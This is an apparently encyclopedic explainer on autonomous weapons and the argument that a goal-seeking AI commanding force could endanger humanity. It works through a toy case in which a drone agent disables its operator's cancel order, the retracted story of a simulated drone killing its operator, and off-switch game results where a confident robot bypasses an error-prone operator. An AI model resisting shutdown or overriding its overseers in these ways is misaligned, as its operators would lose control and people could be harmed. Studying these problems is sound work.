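# Whether an artificial intelligence in control of weapons could threaten humanity, and how that threat differs from military automation

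## Which weapons already act without a human decision?

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Mines are a simple example, and armies and navies have laid them for centuries. Since the 1970s, warships have carried guns that can find and shoot down an incoming missile without a person firing them. More recently, some drones in the war in Ukraine have steered themselves onto a target after losing contact with their pilot.

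The debate over whether an artificial intelligence (AI) in control of weapons could threaten humanity is mostly about general-purpose models and AI agents, although people often illustrate it with these machines. A mine, a naval gun and a homing drone are each a narrow system, which is built for one task and has a fixed goal and a small, fixed set of actions. A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of task without being built separately for each. Today it is usually a large language model of the kind behind ChatGPT. An AI agent is such a model connected to tools, so that it plans, acts, observes the result and continues until it judges a task done.

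Misalignment is a difference between what a system pursues and what its makers or operators want. Loss of control means that the people responsible for a system can no longer stop or correct what it does in time. A catastrophe kills a very large number of people, while extinction leaves no survivors. Writers often treat the two as the same, though a war that killed a billion people would still leave about seven billion alive.

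### Automatic, automated, autonomous

Military writers often sort weapons that act on their own into three grades. An automatic weapon, such as an explosive charge attached to a tripwire, responds to one simple trigger in one fixed way. An automated weapon follows a programme that may use several measurements and many steps, but an engineer who knew the rules and the measurements could work out what it would do. The operator of an autonomous weapon sets a task and some limits, and the machine works out the rest. The operator knows what kind of target it will attack, but perhaps not which one or when.

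The line between automated and autonomous weapons is not sharp, and governments draw it in different places. Britain's Ministry of Defence reserves "autonomous" for a system that can decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight. By that definition, a ship's defensive gun is only automated, however little the crew does. The United States Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, so the same gun counts as autonomous. France has used a much narrower definition, under which a weapon must be able to change its own rules of operation. Probably no weapon in service meets it. The American definition has become the usual one, and it is close to the one that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the main campaign groups use.

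The American test does not consider whether a weapon uses AI. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that a weapon is autonomous because of what it does, whatever it looks like. A large military drone is not an autonomous weapon if a remote pilot aims and fires, and some autonomous weapons run on software with no AI in it.

A second set of terms describes a person's role in "the loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, a person must order each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person supervises and can call off the attack. With a human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after the weapon is activated.

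These labels describe how a weapon is used as much as the weapon itself, since operators can switch many systems between modes. The labels also don't indicate how much time a person has to intervene. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers five kilometres in about 17 seconds, so a sailor who is "on the loop" of a defensive gun has a few seconds to notice a mistake and stop it. Navies let the gun fire by itself because time is so short.

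### From the land mine to the targeting screen

The land mine is one of the simplest weapons that act without a human decision. In a typical mine, the fuze sets off the charge when a foot or a wheel presses hard enough on the plate. The designer can set the pressure threshold so that a tank triggers the mine and a person on foot does not, but the mine cannot tell a soldier from a farmer, and it stays live after the war ends. People choose where to lay it but make no decisions after that. Some definitions of autonomous weapons include mines, while others exclude them because a mine hardly "selects" anything.

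The American Phalanx is a rapid-firing 20-millimetre gun with its own radar that defends a ship at close range. Its search radar picks up an object, and its computer works out the object's speed and course. If these match the criteria that the crew has set for a threat to the ship, a second radar tracks the object and the gun fires. This radar follows both the target and the shells so that the computer can correct the aim, and then the system goes back to searching. The gun can only turn, track and shoot within a short distance of the ship. Similar equipment protects tanks against rockets, and missile-defence batteries such as Israel's Iron Dome also have automatic targeting functions.

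A loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead, does this kind of search over enemy ground, circling until it finds a target to crash into. The Israeli Harpy attacks radars. *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), an article by the international lawyer Aurel Sari published by the Lieber Institute, describes how it works. A crew can launch the Harpy into a designated area without knowing where any target is. It orbits and listens for radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives on a confirmed match. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy breaks off the attack.

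People still make important decisions, but only before launch. They decide that hostile radars are lawful targets, which signatures go into the library, and how close a match must be. Sari argues that none of these decisions settles whether the particular object under the weapon is what it seems. A commander may be right that rocket launchers are military targets, but the object a sensor has detected may still be an ice-cream van. In a weapon like the Harpy, the machine makes that final check. Radar signals are at least fairly distinctive. The Lieber Institute article contrasts the Harpy with the SPICE-250, a guided bomb whose recognition mode compares its camera image with learned features of target types. Those features are stand-ins for what matters legally, so more of the judgement is left to the software.

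Cameras also guide the attack drones in Ukraine, where radio jamming has pushed both sides to put more of the steering on board. Usually, a pilot marks a target on the video feed, and software on the drone then tracks it and adjusts the course. If jamming cuts the link, the drone continues towards the same target. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator and now an analyst in Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment, called this "target lock" in an interview with Business Insider, which Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал* retells in Bulgarian. The mid-range Hornet, which uses target lock, connects to its pilot through a Starlink satellite terminal, and a steep dive can break that connection even without jamming. Ukrainian firms also sell the function separately. The TFL-1 module, from the company The Fourth Law, fits different drones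 and lets the pilot choose the target before machine vision takes over.

Target lock requires a person to choose what the drone hits, but the Hornet can apparently attack without that choice. According to Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, experts told the BBC that it can identify and track targets by itself after being launched towards a designated area. One of them, Nick Brown of the defence-information company Janes, described Ukraine sending hundreds of these munitions towards a rough area over 100 miles away, with AI directing them onto Russian equipment as they find it. Developers trained the software on thousands of hours of war footage. The Harpy finds targets in the same way, but uses radar signals instead of images. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman said such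 software compares the camera image with preloaded examples and adjusts the engines or control surfaces to fly at the match, without understanding the situation as an operator does.

How often Ukraine uses drones this way is hard to establish. Dnes.bg reports that people still largely choose the targets. Activists at the November 2026 weapons talks in Geneva said that drones able to strike independently had been used in select instances but not widely rolled out, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV. An expert quoted by UNN described wider use, saying that AI target selection and recognition is visible practically every time Ukrainian units show their long-range strikes on Russian supply lines, although the units choose which strikes to show.

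In June 2026 a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told New Scientist that drones with no human oversight had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier, in a ten-drone attack that would be the first of its kind. Nobody has confirmed the claim. Most of the people who talk about these weapons make them, fly them or campaign against them, and video from a drone does not show whether a person or the software picked the target. The safest conclusion for late 2026 is that target lock is routine and that drones that search an area for their own targets are in use, but less widely.

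Decision-support systems, which propose targets or plans to a human who formally decides, belong in the same range, though they are not weapons. The main American one, the Maven Smart System, gathers satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one screen, marks objects of possible interest and helps staff turn them into a list of targets. It is used along the kill chain, the military sequence from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result, but a person approves the strike and another system carries it out. Unlike a mine or a Harpy, the software cannot set off an explosion in response to what it detects. The Lieber Institute article distinguishes such software from autonomous weapons, which select targets themselves instead of informing a person's choice.

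That line is clear on paper but may be less so in a busy headquarters. An officer with forty proposals to approve in an hour is in the loop by every definition, but can give each one only ninety seconds and may have little to check it against except the same software's display.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that a machine has hunted people by itself concerns the Kargu-2, a small four-rotor drone with an explosive charge, made by the Turkish company STM. In 2020, forces allied with the government in Tripoli were driving back the army of the commander Khalifa Haftar. A United Nations panel of experts reported in March 2021 that drones and autonomous weapons "such as" the Kargu-2 had hunted down retreating troops and supply convoys. The panel said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data connection to an operator. Newspapers picked up the passage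 two months later, and one ran a headline about a drone attacking a human being "without being told to".

The panel described what the weapon could do and placed it at the scene of the fighting, but did not establish that a Kargu-2 chose its own target in any particular attack or that one killed anybody. The chief executive of STM, the drone's manufacturer, said that it cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. The company has its own reasons for saying so, and the panel's description of the programming suggests otherwise. There is good evidence that the drone was used in Libya, but no public proof of how it found its targets. Wreckage would not settle the question, because a Kargu-2 would leave much the same debris whether a pilot steered it to the target or it found the target on its own.

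### What states have agreed to call autonomous

States have no agreed legal definition of an autonomous weapon. In September 2026, after more than a decade of talks, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons accepted a non-binding text on autonomous weapons by consensus, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The convention is a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. News agencies differed on what to call the new text, and The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described it as "defining" autonomous weapons.

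The chair of the talks was more careful, calling the paragraph a "working characterization" in the 4 September session, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. Türkiye said for the record that it understood the wording as only descriptive. In November the parties gave themselves until 2028 to develop a possible agreement, without committing to binding rules.

The characterization centers on a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by its operator. Negotiators dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it that December, and the Lieber Institute article criticizes them for never settling what selecting a target consists of. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair settled two points of interpretation. Whether a system qualifies depends on what it can do, regardless of its designers' purpose. A weapon also still qualifies if people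 set the category of target in advance but the machine determines which objects in that category to attack.

On this reading, the Kargu-2 would count as an autonomous weapon if it has the capability the panel described, whichever mode its users chose in Libya. The Harpy also counts, although it only hunts radars. A general-purpose model that planned a whole air campaign would seem not to count, as long as a person picked each target.

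## Why might an AI that controls weapons endanger humanity?

The argument that an AI could endanger humanity starts from what the system is working towards, so it could apply even to a campaign-planning model that the Geneva text seems to leave out. It has six premises:

1. The system pursues a goal. It makes plans to bring about some outcome and changes them when conditions change.
2. That goal differs from what people want.
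3. Many different goals make the same instrumental goals useful. An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues because it helps to reach another goal. Examples are staying switched on, keeping resources and avoiding correction.
4. The system is capable enough to act on those instrumental goals when people try to stop it.
5. It commands force, such as weapons.
6. People cannot undo the result.

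The argument depends on all six. A homing missile that locks onto the wrong ship uses force against a target its makers did not intend, but it does nothing to stop them from fixing the next one. A chess program plans well but controls only chess pieces. There are separate disputes about whether machines have goals in the sense the argument requires and whether any arsenal could leave no survivors.

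### Who defends which premise

The premise about instrumental goals comes mainly from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that a harmless goal does not make a system harmless, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives and expected them to appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them. In 2012 Bostrom gave the idea its usual form, the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents will probably pursue the same instrumental goals because these help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists such instrumental goals as preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's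 own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring more resources.

Bostrom also defends the premise about capability by comparing hardware speeds. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip runs through some two billion cycles a second. The comparison shows that machines have room to outperform brains, but not that they will, because clock speed doesn't measure how fast a machine thinks.

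Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, summed up the case for AI self-preservation with the remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't finish the task once it is off. Russell is also a main defender of the premise that an AI's goals will differ from what people want, because people cannot write down everything they care about. His 2019 book *Human Compatible* proposes machines that pursue human objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are.

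The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out a step-by-step argument for how capable AI would cause a catastrophe. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy. These systems make and carry out plans using a model of the world good enough to represent what would happen if they gained more computing power or if people tried to switch them off. He argues that companies and governments will have strong reasons to build such systems because they will be very useful, but that building one that never seeks power in unintended ways will be much harder than building one that looks good enough to deploy. He expects some deployed systems to seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage, and argues that their power-seeking will grow until nearly all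 of humanity has permanently lost control of its future.

Each step is conditional on the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply. Six steps with a 60% chance each would have a combined probability of just under 5%. Carlsmith gave the steps different probabilities, and his total was about 5% by 2070 when he published the report in April 2021. He raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. He described the estimate as subjective and highly unstable. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates his chain, lists as a precondition that some systems will be able to distinguish training from deployment. Such a system could behave well in tests and differently in service, so good test results would be less reassuring.

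None of these writers starts from weapons. Carlsmith's report gives a long list of ways an AI could seek power, including hacking, making backup copies and misleading overseers, and ends it with overpowering people directly. If an army gave such a system weapons, the system would not need to acquire them, but the rest of the argument would still have to hold. The outcome Carlsmith describes is also humanity's permanent loss of power, which people could survive.

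### Why misalignment alone is not enough

Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electricity grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a fault in its objectives makes it supply only one during certain storms. The fault may do serious harm, but engineers can notice it and take the system offline. The system becomes far more dangerous if it also hacks into other computers to plan its deliveries better, or resists the engineers. Such resistance would distinguish it from a hazard like radioactive contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it up.

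An early experiment shows how a system can learn to control resources without being rewarded for it. OpenAI trained two teams of programs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to block the entrance to their room. The seekers learned to get in with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to fetch the ramp first and lock it inside. Nobody had tried to discourage this behaviour, and it is unclear how much the programs planned. The experiment is therefore better evidence that resources are useful than that a carefully trained system would seize them.

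Sceptics point out that people also plan and understand power, yet most of them never try to seize any. Carlsmith replies that whether people try depends on how easily they could get it. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Law, conscience and rivals of similar strength hold people back, and a much more capable machine might not face the same limits.

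Another objection, which Carlsmith links to the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, is that humans inherited their desire for power from evolution, and machines did not evolve. This does not answer the argument about instrumental goals, which does not depend on an inherited desire. A better version is that developers can train AI systems not to seek power, whereas nobody steered evolution away from it. The trained system would have to understand that resisting its operator would serve its goal, yet never plan to resist. Carlsmith thinks this would be "a delicate dance", but he accepts that it might prove easy, which he says would be great news. Much of the disagreement about the whole argument is over how hard that training is.

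### The arithmetic of a cancelled mission

Suppose an AI agent controls a drone, and its only goal is to complete its mission. The operator cancels the mission with probability 0.3, for reasons unrelated to its chance of success. If the mission isn't cancelled, it succeeds with probability 0.9. The agent scores 1 for a completed mission and 0 for a failed or cancelled one. It can disable the cancel order beforehand, but doing so lowers its score by 0.05.

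Obeying the order is worth 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, because the mission then runs with probability 0.7. Disabling the order is worth 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85. An agent that picks the higher value disables the order, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive or defy the operator. To reverse the choice, designers have to raise the penalty for disabling the order from 0.05 to more than 0.27.

This result depends on three assumptions:

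- **The goal gives no weight to the order.** If the agent scored an obeyed cancellation at 0.9, the same as a mission that runs, obeying would be worth 0.90 and would beat 0.85.
- **The agent can foresee that the operator may cancel.** A system with no model of its operator has nothing to prevent.
- **It has an action that prevents cancellation.** A ship's defensive gun can only turn, track and fire, so it has no such action.

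If the operator cancelled only one mission in twenty, the agent would gain 0.045 and lose 0.05 by disabling the order, so it would obey even without a penalty. The same agent could therefore look obedient in an exercise with few cancellations and disable the order in a campaign with many.

### The drone that was said to attack its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a very similar story at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* reproduces the society's summary. In a simulation, Hamilton said, a drone had to find surface-to-air missile sites and got points for destroying the missiles, but a human operator gave the final go-ahead. When the operator refused permission, the drone killed the operator for keeping it from its objective. The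 trainers then made it lose points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

The story spread quickly before Hamilton withdrew it. He told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. He also said the Air Force had not tested any weaponized AI in this way, real or simulated, and an Air Force spokeswoman denied that the simulation took place. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) found no evidence for the original account and could not establish who devised the thought experiment. Full Fact could not check every simulation the Air Force might have run, and The War Zone noted that headquarters might not know of an obscure test at one base. Still, the only source for the event has retracted it, so it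 should not count as evidence of how any AI behaves.

Hamilton also said nobody would need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible, but its plausibility depends on some strange design choices. The War Zone asked how a drone that needed human approval for each strike could have struck the operator without it. It also asked why the designers would deduct points for attacking friendly forces when they could have blocked such attacks, for instance by using software to put an area off limits.

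As a thought experiment, the story illustrates a weakness of penalties. Suppose the agent in the arithmetic above can stop the cancel order either by killing the operator or by destroying the tower, with 0.05 deducted for either action. A further penalty of 0.5 for killing the operator lowers the value of that option to 0.35, below the 0.63 for obeying. Destroying the tower is still worth 0.85, because nobody thought to add a penalty for it.

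### What the power-seeking theorems prove

A drone that gets points only for destroying missiles has one badly chosen goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked how many possible goals would reward similar behaviour. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and a reward function gives each state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing the actions that collect the most reward the environment allows.

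They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In symbols,

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V\* is the most reward an agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s already. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over a range of reward functions. An agent that can reach many states scores high on this measure, because it can probably reach a high-reward state whatever the reward function is. A switched-off agent scores low for most reward functions, because it is stuck in one state.

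A small case shows how the proof works. An agent can go left, where it is switched off for good, or right, where it can choose between two other states and stay there. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three end states in six ways, and shutdown gets the 3 in two of them. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward therefore goes right in four cases out of six. With a thousand end states, shutdown has the highest reward in only one case in a thousand.

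The theorems generalize this count. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of reshuffling its rewards among the states. If one choice offers a copy of everything another offers, plus more, then under certain conditions more of the reshuffled functions favour the choice with more options. So for agents that maximize average reward, optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, the paper's example, a ghost's touch leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes within reach. Most reward functions make it best to avoid the ghost, even those that don't resemble the game's real score.

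The proofs assume a finite number of states, an agent that can observe which state it is in, and a policy that is exactly optimal. The paper acknowledges that most real tasks are only partly observable and that trained systems are rarely optimal. It predicts that its main conclusions will carry over to these cases but does not prove it.

For weapons, the bigger limitation is probably the method of counting goals. A random reshuffling of rewards is as likely to reward a drone for hovering over an empty field as for hitting a target. Engineers choose goals on purpose, and the theorems don't give the probability that a carefully chosen goal rewards resistance to shutdown. Turner and colleagues make the same point but add that it may be hard to specify a goal without bad incentives.

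Power in this mathematical sense also does not necessarily threaten anyone. A robot that avoids breaking a vase is seeking power, because an intact vase leaves more options open. The authors conjectured that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but wrote that they did not yet formally understand whether or when power-seeking policies disempower others.

Later work relaxed the assumption of optimality. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results to a wide range of decision procedures, including any that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the theory to trained systems, which tend to seek power for most settings of the reward function insofar as they optimize the reward used in training. Training doesn't guarantee that a model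 will optimize that reward, so this condition may not hold. The theorems are good support for the claim that the same instrumental goals serve many ends, but much weaker support for a prediction about any particular weapon.

### Building a system that accepts correction

In a 1951 radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". This works only if the machine does not interfere with the switch. In 2015 the AI researcher Nate Soares and colleagues studied how to adjust a system's goal so that it would accept shutdown but otherwise behave as before. At best, their method made the system indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

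*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell et al., 2016) takes a different approach. It models a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a human, but which is uncertain what that is. The robot can bypass the human and act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

If U is the action's value to the human, acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U, and switching off is worth 0. If the human always decides correctly, she stops the action only when U is negative, so waiting for her decision is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0. This is never less than the value of acting or switching off, and it is greater whenever the robot is uncertain whether U is positive or negative. The robot leaves the switch alone because the human's use of it gives the robot information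 about what she wants.

The incentive can disappear when the human makes mistakes. Suppose that a strike is worth +1 to the operator if it is right and −2 if it is wrong:

| Robot's estimate that the strike is right | Act without asking | Wait for an operator who never errs | Wait for an operator who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

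A robot that is 70% sure its action is right gains by waiting for its operator's decision, whether or not the operator makes mistakes, but one that is 99% sure does better to bypass an operator who makes them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler alone to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

They also derive an exact condition for a robot whose estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Its incentive to wait is

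Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C),

where π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action proceed. E[π′(U)] measures how closely her decisions follow the action's real value, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. If Δ is positive, the robot waits. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the bell curve and the original model of human error typically unrealistic. It solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) takes up the case in which the players cannot observe everything.

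This design would be hard to apply in war. An officer who approves a strike every ninety seconds will make mistakes, and a very confident system would have a reason to bypass that officer. An enemy might also try to forge cancel orders, so a military system may need to doubt some of the orders it receives. The original off-switch game has a single round, and the robot learns what the human wants only from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

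Uncertainty about what the human wants also makes the robot less useful. In simulations of the game, its usefulness fell more sharply when it had more actions to choose from, which is a problem for a general-purpose agent. More fundamentally, the game assumes that the robot's goal is already to serve the human. If training had produced some other goal, the system would have no reason to wait just because it was unsure what its operator wanted. The game shows that a capable system could have good reason to accept correction, but it doesn't show how to train such a system.

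### Who accepts the conclusion in 2026

Some of the people who build AI systems take the danger seriously. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the United Nations Security Council in September 2026 that AI could pose a risk to all of humanity "if mismanaged", as quoted in a Common Dreams opinion article. The same month, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher at the company, responded by estimating a more than 10% chance that AI systems kill all humans within ten years, although he called the risk from existing models low. His estimate is a personal judgement about AI in general, whether or not anyone gives it weapons.

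President Donald Trump has called the idea that AI will take over the world and destroy humanity a "hoax", according to Common Dreams. That rejects the conclusion without identifying a wrong premise. LeCun disputes the premise that AI would try to preserve itself, arguing that even superintelligent machines will have no desire to do so unless someone programs it into them. The example of the agent with the cancel order challenges this view, because the agent disables the order even though nobody programmed self-preservation into it. But it does so only because the example gives it a goal and has it choose whatever serves that goal best, and critics doubt that real machines have goals in that sense.

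## Are such systems too simple to have aims?

People who doubt that machines have goals may mean either of two things. Some think that a weapon's software has no aims at all, so a torpedo is no more trying to do something than a mousetrap is. Others agree that a machine could be very clever but deny that it would try to survive or dominate anyone, because it did not evolve. Someone can accept either claim and reject the other. A homing missile, for example, might well have an aim but no tendency to protect itself, since it destroys itself when it succeeds.

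An aim is an outcome that a system steers towards by changing its behaviour when conditions change, whether or not the system is conscious. A thrown stone has no aim in this sense, because its flight does not respond to where the target is. Torpedoes that follow their targets are a harder case, and philosophers have argued about them since the 1940s.

### The purposeful torpedo

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but according to *The Birth of Cybernetics* it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as action that narrows the gap between the current state and an intended one. He and Bigelow developed the idea with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth in a 1943 paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. *Behavior,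 Purpose and Teleology* called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, and defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event.

They thought that only some machines are purposeful. A clock serves its designer's purpose, but its movement does not work towards any final condition. A gun can be fired at random, so hitting something is not part of how it works. But they called a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful", because signals from the target correct its course, a process engineers call negative feedback.

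Suppose a torpedo measures the angle e between its course and the direction of a ship, and each second turns back by k times that angle. One second later, the angle is

e′ = (1 − k) × e.

If a torpedo turns by half its heading error at each step, an error of 40 degrees shrinks to 20, then 10, then 5. The present error can cause each turn, but the hit cannot, because it has not happened yet. If the torpedo instead turns by 2.5 times the error, it overshoots. The error grows from 40 degrees to 60 on the other side, then to 90 and 135, and the torpedo misses. Rosenblueth and his co-authors described this failure in a light-seeking machine and compared it to the movements of patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

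They also ranked purposeful behaviour by how much prediction it requires. An amoeba merely follows a source, while a cat runs to where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes a higher order of prediction, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. A ship's defensive gun that calculates the paths of a missile and of its own shells would rank with the stone-thrower. Because the ranking measures only prediction, a system can rank high even if it has few actions to choose from.

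### What Taylor objected to

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) thought that these definitions were far too broad. He pointed out that if any change of a thing relative to its surroundings counts as behaviour, then a motionless object behaves whenever other things move around it. He also complained that the 1943 article never defined "correlation". The word ordinarily means only that two things stand in some relation, and a boulder at the bottom of a hill stands in a definite relation to the valley floor.

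Taylor's more serious objection was that nobody can identify a machine's goal without tacitly relying on people's purposes. A spent torpedo ends up in some relation to the ship, but also to the seabed. We say its goal was the ship because we know what navies use torpedoes for. In a second article, Taylor explained purpose in terms of belief and desire, which a torpedo lacks unless those words mean much less than usual.

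In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor's objections to the original article. As Tugby (2024) recounts in *The property of goal-directedness*, they noted that a weapon's internal organization could direct it at innocent victims, contrary to its designer's intentions. If a machine's goal were by definition whatever its maker intended, misalignment would be impossible. An account of aims therefore has to find them in the system itself.

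Later philosophers tried to do so with two properties. A system is plastic if it reaches the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome. A homing torpedo has both properties within limits. But a torpedo that always overshoots never reaches a ship, so its results cannot show that ships are its goal. The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised the same difficulty with a cat crouching at an empty mousehole, whose behaviour is equally consistent with waiting for a mouse or a bird.

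The natural answer is that the cat would have chased a mouse if one had appeared. Tugby argues that the most obvious definitions based on what would have happened either face counterexamples or become vacuous, so philosophers have not settled the matter. Engineers judging a weapon can still usefully ask what it would do if conditions changed, because they can often change the conditions and observe the result.

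### Dennett's thermostat

In work collected in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett approached the problem by describing three ways to predict what something will do. In the physical stance, the observer uses the laws of nature and the object's make-up. In the design stance, the observer assumes that the object works as its designer meant it to, which is how most people predict what an alarm clock will do. In the intentional stance, the observer treats the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

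Dennett held that anything whose behaviour this third method reliably predicts has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters. A thermostat qualifies because it predictably turns on the heating when it "believes" that the room is at 17 degrees and "wants" it at 20. A lectern does not qualify, because saying that it wants to stay where it is predicts nothing that was not already obvious.

Dennett accepted the thermostat as a very modest case of a system with beliefs. Its beliefs are so few that they are hardly about rooms or heat at all, because the same switch attached to a float would keep a water tank full, like the float valve in a toilet.

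If a thermostat counts as having an aim, then so does a weapon's software. But nobody worries that a thermostat will resist an engineer, so the safety argument needs more than a system that people can conveniently describe as wanting something.

### Turning the question into arithmetic

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, gave Dennett's idea a mathematical form. They describe a device directly, by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent by a goal that it acts to achieve. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an observed system is an agent:

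P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) × P(agent) / P(behaviour).

They applied the method to the paths of an object in a small grid world. For example, suppose an object makes ten moves on a grid of 100 squares, with four possible directions each time, and every move lies on the only shortest path to one particular square. If the object were a device with a random rule for each square it visits, the chance of this path would be one in 4¹⁰, or about one in a million. If it were an agent, equally likely to be heading for any of the squares, the chance would be one in 100. An observer who started with even odds should therefore favour the agent by about 10,000 to 1.

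The answer changes if a short device rule also fits. Suppose all ten moves were north and the observer thought one device in ten would always go north. The device is then favoured by ten to one. Similarly, the short rule "turn towards the louder side" predicts almost everything a homing torpedo does, and calling the torpedo an agent that wants to reach the ship adds very little.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure by degrees how well a goal predicts a system's choices. For a goal expressed as a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number, their measure is

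MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π[ Σ ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|D|) ) ].

Here π is the system's actual way of choosing. The sum runs over its decisions D, each with |D| options and with information Pa_D available at the time. Each comparison policy π′ is as random as possible while achieving a given average level of U. The measure is how much better the best of these policies predicts the system's decisions than random guessing does.

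For a single choice between left and right, where one direction serves the goal, a system that always picks that direction scores 1 bit, the maximum. A system that picks it 90% of the time scores 0.53 bits, and one that picks it half the time scores 0. The score is also 0 if the choice makes no difference to U, however regular the behaviour.

When nobody knows the goal, the method searches a set of possible utility functions for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. This partly answers Taylor, because it infers the goal from behaviour instead of taking it from the designer, but the result depends on which goals the researchers include in the search. The measure also describes behaviour only in a given environment, so a torpedo that always turns the right way scores as highly for those turns as a human helmsman. Researchers would have to change the environment to tell the two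 apart.

### Reversing the rudder

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions affected the world differently. They would adapt because their old actions would no longer bring about the same outcome.

If the torpedo's rudder is reversed, an order to turn left turns it right. Each error is then (1 + k) times the last one. With k at 0.5, an error of 40 degrees grows to 60, then 90, then 135, and the torpedo heads away from the ship. The sensor still measures the growing error every second, but nothing in the torpedo uses those measurements to revise the steering rule. θ has changed but π has not, so the torpedo fails the test.

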